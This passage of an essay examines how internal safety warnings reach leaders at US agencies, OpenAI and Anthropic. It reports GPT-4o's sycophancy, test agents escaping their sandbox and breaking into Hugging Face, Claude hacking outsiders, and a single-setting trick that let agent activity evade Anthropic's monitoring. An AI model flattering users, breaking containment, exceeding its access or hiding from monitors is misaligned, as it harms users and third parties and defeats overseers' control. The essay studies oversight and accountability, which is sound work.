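*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes warnings from three parts of the US government. A GSA team sent senior officials a study that found Grok had "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it tended to go along with harmful requests when it had no added safeguards. In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency concluded that Grok had security problems that other models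 did not. At the Pentagon, the team led by Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson resigned that February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper.

Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates AI models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. Neither xAI nor Musk responded to the newspaper.

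Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and Johnson, when asked, only pointed to a post in which he praised his team. But the newspaper quoted the GSA study directly, and Gruenbaum did not dispute in his statement that the study existed. There is good evidence that officials gave written warnings and that some reached senior people. Futurism, retelling the report, says that concerns at the GSA reached its head, Ed Forst. There is much less evidence about what the Pentagon's leaders read or how they weighed it.

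The warnings had some effect at the GSA, which kept Grok off USAi, a platform where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns, although it told staff to put xAI's logo on the site. The Pentagon had reasons for wanting Grok. Officials had found it good at playing an adversary in war games, and xAI had agreed to let the military use it for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do with its own model. A leader could know about all the warnings and still decide that these advantages were worth the risk.

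If somebody at the Pentagon did make that judgement, the public has no signed record of it. OMB's memo did not require one, because its rules on risk acceptance and waivers do not apply to AI in national security systems. In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about Grok's security, or whether the department had evaluated them before granting access. Congress could borrow the British procedure for confidential directions, and require the Pentagon to show the chairs of the House and Senate armed services committees the officials' objections and the signed decision to go ahead.

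## OpenAI: objections before product launches and tests

Unlike the officials who doubted Grok, the people who test OpenAI's models work for the company that is waiting to release them. Their doubts are on public record in three cases: a ChatGPT update in April 2025, the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account, and a hacking test that led to a real break-in in July 2026.

### The board and the safety teams

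On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the biggest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but that power was of little use once the staff could take the company's work elsewhere. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, set up ten months earlier to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders had resigned, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

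OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety staff since then. It closed a team that studied readiness for more capable AI in October 2024, and a small "mission alignment" team in February 2026, whose members moved to other work. A reorganisation doesn't prove that anyone's advice was unwelcome, but staff then have to work out again whom to warn. Some have taken their concerns outside the company. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* observed in July 2024 that employees kept voicing "grave concerns" in the press and on podcasts. Two months earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising it.

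### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By the third day staff could see that it was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping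 sycophancy in check. In terms of the yes-men model, OpenAI had raised *k*, the penalty for disagreeing with the boss, who in this case is the user.

Staff tested the new version in three ways before launch, none of which measured sycophancy. They ran it through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. They also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Then they gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and those users seemed to like it.

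In-house experts had also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not call the problem sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. It does not name the decision-maker or say whether the testers ever put their case to that person.

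Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then changed its launch rules to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would also act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

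These rules make testers' judgement an official part of the decision, which it wasn't before. They don't specify how much unease is enough to stop a launch, and unlike NASA's technical authorities, testers have no power to refuse a signature. The rules also don't require executives who overrule testers in future to sign anything.

### A measured gain against an unmeasured worry

The testers had no figure to weigh against the user data, which can be extremely precise. Suppose the old version received 100,000 ratings, 80 per cent of them favourable, and the new version received another 100,000, 81 per cent of them favourable. The margin of error on that one-point gain would be about a third of a point. Nobody could say how many people a sycophantic model would harm, or how badly, and people in a meeting can easily treat an unknown harm as zero.

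The precision was no help here, because people tend to like flattery and a sycophantic model should be expected to do well in a popularity test. Take some invented figures. One update in ten has a serious hidden fault of this kind. Testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Users prefer 90 per cent of the faulty updates to the old version, but only 60 per cent of the sound ones. If the testers are uneasy and the users are happy, the odds that the update is faulty are

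(1/9) × (0.6/0.2) × (0.9/0.6) = 1/2

which is a one-in-three chance. The testers' unease alone would have made it one in four. So in this example the good user scores, which were OpenAI's reason to go ahead, should have made it more worried. (The sum assumes that testers and users react independently once one knows whether the update is faulty.)

OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about acting on hunches. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, and says that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. A company that held back every model that bothered somebody would release very little. But a vague worry can at least be a reason to investigate further. OpenAI's staff were already thinking about sycophancy, and could have asked the old and new versions the same leading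 questions and compared the answers. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing also wanted to investigate a concern. OpenAI has not explained why the update could not wait a week.

Expert judgement has counted for more when it favoured release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was over whether the model could act by itself over long periods, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it had relied on substitute tests, "confirmed by internal expert judgments", including those of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought OpenAI was using a nonexistent ambiguity as an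 excuse. Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI could check for one by counting how often its experts' opinions on unmeasured risks have delayed a launch and how often they have cleared one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), the company's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police if the case involved an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

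Under this rule, the messages had to point to violence that was imminent as well as real. The attack came about eight months later, so the employees could have been right about the danger while their leaders applied the rule correctly. In that case, the rule was at fault.

Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police. The Standard and Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) both rely on the Wall Street Journal, but in one, leaders turned the employees down, and in the other, the group of about a dozen employees decided against alerting the authorities themselves. Other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler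 Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province bases this allegation on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the suit adds no new testimony on this point.

By late February 2026, OpenAI said it had changed its policy and would have sent the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police under the new version. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised further steps to satisfy Canada's federal government.

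A looser rule would lead to more police reports about people who were not going to attack anyone. If one in 500 of the users whom staff flag for violent talk went on to attack somebody, reporting them all would send the police to 499 other people for each attacker. But a dozen employees do not argue over every flagged account, and the ones they do argue over are presumably more dangerous than most. OpenAI could keep a strict threshold for ordinary cases and send any case in which several employees recommend a referral to one named person, who would have to write down the reasons for refusing. That would also have made clear who decided.

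### What employees knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident shows that several employees had seen signs of trouble.

Around 26 May an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that an internal software service had been seriously compromised and took it offline. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July.

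The leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity in early July, nearly six weeks after the team's observation in May. That looks like a failure to pass a warning up to leaders. The advice of 27 June failed differently, because people examined the evidence and recommended carrying on. A rule protecting dissenters would not have helped there, since nobody is known to have dissented.

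Months before the break-in, two other employees had emailed top executives to complain about the safeguards, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. The employees wrote that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that no new security measures followed. Reporters saw the messages, which makes this much better evidence than a recollection.

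The emails reportedly contained general complaints about monitoring, not a prediction of a break-in, but OpenAI's own report supports their main point. The company had been monitoring its models' written reasoning mostly when employees used them for coding, and much less in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

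Yang Liang (2026), summarising the Times article for the Chinese site DoNews, reports that employees believed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for staff to raise concerns. He said it had slowed some of its research and was strengthening its tests.

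People at OpenAI had thought about this danger long before 2026. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they ran on (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Herbert-Voss left partly because this was difficult to defend against. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner was among the employees who worried about the company's security after a hacker got into a staff discussion forum in 2023.

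On 27 June the responders saw no reason to stop, but OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. It now expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The company is also working out which behaviour staff must report upwards and who has the right to halt a test.

The new procedure starts when a monitor or an employee detects a model misbehaving. The two employees who wrote to the executives were saying that nobody was looking properly for misbehaviour. They had not detected any themselves, so an email like theirs would still not start the 30-minute clock.

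### What the states demand and allege

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve everything relating to "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing, and warned that it could face court sanctions if it did not. They also demanded that nobody at the company suffer for reporting unlawful or harmful activity, and that OpenAI stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it was able to run one responsibly. Later that month Alabama subpoenaed documents to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

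By early October OpenAI had dismissed members of its safety team involved in investigating the break-in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees had published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI had answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals are not evidence of retaliation unless the reasons for them turn out to be bad, but like Olly Robbins's sacking, they may make colleagues more cautious.

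California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue.

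The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. Pusateri said the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The remedy depends on which it did. If the company missed the signs, it needs better monitoring and a faster way to get warnings to its leaders. If executives saw the signs and pressed on to meet a release date, better monitoring will only give them more warnings to ignore. The technical report mostly describes missed signs and the Times describes ignored ones, so OpenAI may have missed some warnings and ignored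 others.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reported that the state's attorney general accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" and putting children at risk. He also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, Altman would be personally responsible for going ahead despite warnings, much as a minister is after issuing a ministerial direction.

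### Where the warnings stopped

| Step | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge account | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed | Partly: testers sensed a fault but did not name it | Yes | Yes, about monitoring |
| Voiced | Yes | Yes | Yes, by email |
| Carried to the decision-maker | Apparently | Probably, but accounts differ | The emails, yes; the May observation, apparently not |
| Weighed | User data prevailed | Against the police-referral rule; plaintiffs allege that image counted too | Executives cited the release date |
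| Recorded | In OpenAI's later account, with no named decision-maker | No published record of the debate | In emails that the Times saw |

Employees spoke up in every case in the table, but this may be due more to how cases become public than to anything about OpenAI, since reporters have little to find when employees stay silent.

In hindsight, the warnings look better than they may have at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Expert testers' unease about the April update was an excellent guide if it was the only one that made them uneasy, but of very little use if they had felt the same about all five. OpenAI has not published their reactions to the other four. Outsiders also don't know how many of the accounts that OpenAI staff wanted to report to the police belonged to people who never hurt anybody.

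Nearly all the evidence also comes from people or organisations with a reason to be selective. OpenAI wrote the accounts of the GPT-4o update and the break-in. Its technical report concentrates on technical lessons, while a separate review of how it responds to such incidents continues. The employees who spoke to the Times chose which messages to show. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing as much as it has, since KQED found that California's AI law did not oblige it to report the break-in, and admitting mistakes makes a developer look worse than one that hides them.

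California complains that its subpoenas have so far produced little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including employees' warnings to executives, the replies, and any messages from colleagues who thought the tests were safe.

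## Anthropic: concern shared by leaders and staff while development continues

Outsiders are still trying to find out what OpenAI's employees told their leaders. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive has publicly called for AI development to slow down, and senior researchers say under their own names that AI could kill everyone. Staff there seem to find it fairly easy to voice warnings and have them reach the company's leaders. It is harder to tell whether these warnings change what the company builds.

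### Who signs, and what they have to read

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, in 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house specialists write it, and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The report and comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with plans to develop or release models.

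They must then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. That makes it hard to remove a critic's comments before they reach the top, as Mark Withnell did with the legal objection to Robodebt. But the directors normally see the comments only after the decision, and the policy does not require Amodei or the officer to answer them. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already create.

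When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would gradually gain the power to choose and remove a majority of the directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. They could in principle install a board that would replace a chief executive who ignored a danger. That power may have little effect if the staff side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

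Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. A director can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the reporter from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It has published a separate whistleblowing policy, and it says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. But the process is for reporting breaches, so it does not cover an employee who thinks Anthropic is following the policy but that the policy is too weak. By contrast, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally challenge the agency's policy itself and are entitled to a written decision.

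Anthropic also publishes some of its internal criticism. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an external one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, an internal team that tests Anthropic's safety arguments shared its draft review with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of part of the assessment.

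In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive. That is reasonable, but the change reduces the number of potential critics, and the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important.

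### What the February 2026 revision removed

Anthropic's 2023 policy set safeguards for each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

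Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve, such as a security standard that the think tank RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

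The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match. A revision in April added that it might also pause in other circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

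In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the old policy as conditional on other companies adopting something similar, and had said only that they would revise it as they learned more.

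The revision also makes a safety warning less powerful inside the company. An engineer who showed that a model had passed a threshold without the required safeguards could once point to a promise to stop. Now the engineer must convince Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the danger outweighs the benefits, which include staying ahead of less careful rivals. The old promise worked like a written requirement at NASA but was never as firm, because Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold and could rewrite the policy, as it did.

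### A shared statement and a resignation

On 28 July 2026, staff from competing AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, particularly of AI that designs its own successors. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

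An Anthropic employee needs little courage to sign a statement that the chief executive has also signed. In the yes-men model, an adviser who already agrees with the boss has no reason to distort their advice. The signatures are good evidence that many people in the industry are worried, but they don't show whether those people would object to their own leaders' plans.

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI into how to train AI models. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there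 first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

Two research leads who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

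Hubinger's figure is consistent with the pilot report he had reviewed a year earlier, because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and his estimate covers models that nobody has built yet. A company can sign off every model as low-risk while its researchers expect a later one to be very dangerous. If the company reviews models one at a time, those researchers may have no good moment to object to the direction of development.

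The frankness is still remarkable, given that the Environmental Protection Agency put staff on leave for a far less alarming public letter. There is also some evidence that concern has affected decisions. Nolan wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the mounting worry, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, including the Hugging Face break-in. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says both companies slowed one kind of training to improve safety. But both were also reportedly working on new and more powerful models, and they were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

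### The argument for continuing

Anthropic relies on several premises to explain how people can continue work that they think might kill everyone. It is possible to accept some of these premises without the others.

One argument for continuing is that competitors will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That is plausible if only one company stops. But every company can make the same argument, and each then becomes the competitor that the others cannot let get ahead. Coxon urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. "Pacing the Frontier" fits both views, because it shows that people at rival companies want a way to slow down together but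 don't think one exists yet.

Another premise is that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine reasons to doubt this, which Nathan Calvin of Encode listed in October. They include $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the February revision, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Anthropic had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

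Amodei replied at length that the spending was ordinary business and the revision was necessary flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He gave his own list of things that had lost the company money or political favour, including its support for California's AI safety law, strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic bore these losses, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases. The examples are decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier of AI development.

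Anthropic's strategy assumes that being at the frontier gives it more influence. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards elsewhere by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Anthropic's best example of such influence is its original policy, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But that was in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest model, so Anthropic apparently did not need to be in the lead to have influence. Its influence can also lower standards. Mowshowitz pointed out in February that if the company best known for caution drops a promise to pause, others have less reason to make one.

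The argument also needs a premise that its defenders mention less often, which is that Anthropic's presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the good it does. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic stopped. Suppose that by staying it cuts this risk by a fraction *c*, through research and example, but that the extra competition then raises what remains by a fraction *s*. Staying reduces the risk if

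*R*(1 − *c*)(1 + *s*) < *R*, or *s* < *c*/(1 − *c*)

If Anthropic's good influence cuts the risk by a quarter, its competitive influence must raise it by less than a third for the company to reduce risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect, so confident claims on both sides rest largely on judgement.

*R* has dropped out of the answer, so the comparison comes out the same whether the risk is 1 per cent or 60 per cent. This helps explain how warnings can be so welcome at Anthropic and yet change so little. When Hubinger says the danger exceeds 10 per cent, he is giving his view of *R*, and a leader who reasons this way can agree with him completely and carry on. To change the decision, an adviser would have to argue about *c* and *s*, for instance by showing that Anthropic's own plans are pushing rivals to go faster, which is much less comfortable to tell the people who made those plans.

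The formula compares only staying with stopping. Anthropic could also stay slightly behind the leaders, or keep selling models while refusing to work on AI that improves itself. A high *R* makes those options more attractive, because a given delay then improves safety more. It therefore makes sense that the board and the Trust must approve any report that relies on marginal risk, since this puts the most convenient argument for going ahead before people who did not make the decision.

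Coxon's charge that Anthropic is racing to build what it fears is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because Hubinger and Marks describe the danger in similar terms. Amodei would presumably accept much of the description but deny that it is an objection, since he thinks a company can make the race safer only by taking part in it.

### Outside assessors with staff access

Readers have had to take Anthropic's word for most of this. Embedded assessors, who belong to an outside evaluation body but have staff-like access to a developer, are meant to change that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's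 activity so that it escaped monitoring. A tester working from outside would have had little chance of finding that.

In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, though they could not question the model involved. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having permanent assessors. Altman then promised independent evaluators staff-like access at OpenAI too, as Charnock and colleagues report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

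The first results from Anthropic show that a right to redact can sound narrow but cover a lot of important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a good reason both for safety and commercially. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

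Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that this is much of an improvement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is also small. It takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one reason to please the company, but Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot throw out a government examiner. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of assessors "verifying" safety, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control.

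### What METR concluded

METR has not behaved as if it wanted to please Anthropic. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended) from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic's case on misalignment rests on eight claims. Some concern ability, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern the models' character, or whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm.

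Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models could not do enough damage and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

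The reviewers had worked only from the internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, allowing damaging criticism it could have stopped. It later cut much more from METR's assessment of its research speed, for which METR had far greater access. The amount a company redacts is therefore a poor guide to how much criticism it will tolerate.

Reassurance based on models' limited abilities holds only while those abilities remain limited. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of progress that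 is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, the true rate could be above or below that threshold. Anthropic had complained about this kind of ambiguity in February.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It matters who resolves such a disagreement because, unless the Trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when the public report is heavily redacted and Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

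Anthropic's policy sets out what an outside reviewer should cover but not how the company must respond. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make one senior employee responsible for the response and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Under their proposal, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, which at Anthropic could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government agency if that failed. The Trust is a sensible choice because it has some authority over the board, whereas METR has evidence about the models but no authority over Anthropic. The trustees rely heavily on the company's own briefings, however. If METR could take a disputed finding straight to them, without going through Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer, they would not have to depend on the executives whose decision they were judging.

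## The right to report outside an AI company

METR sees Anthropic's unpublished evidence with Anthropic's permission. Employees already have much of that evidence, and an employee whose concern goes unanswered inside the company may want to take it to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing very valuable shares unless they gave up the right to criticise the company.

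### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

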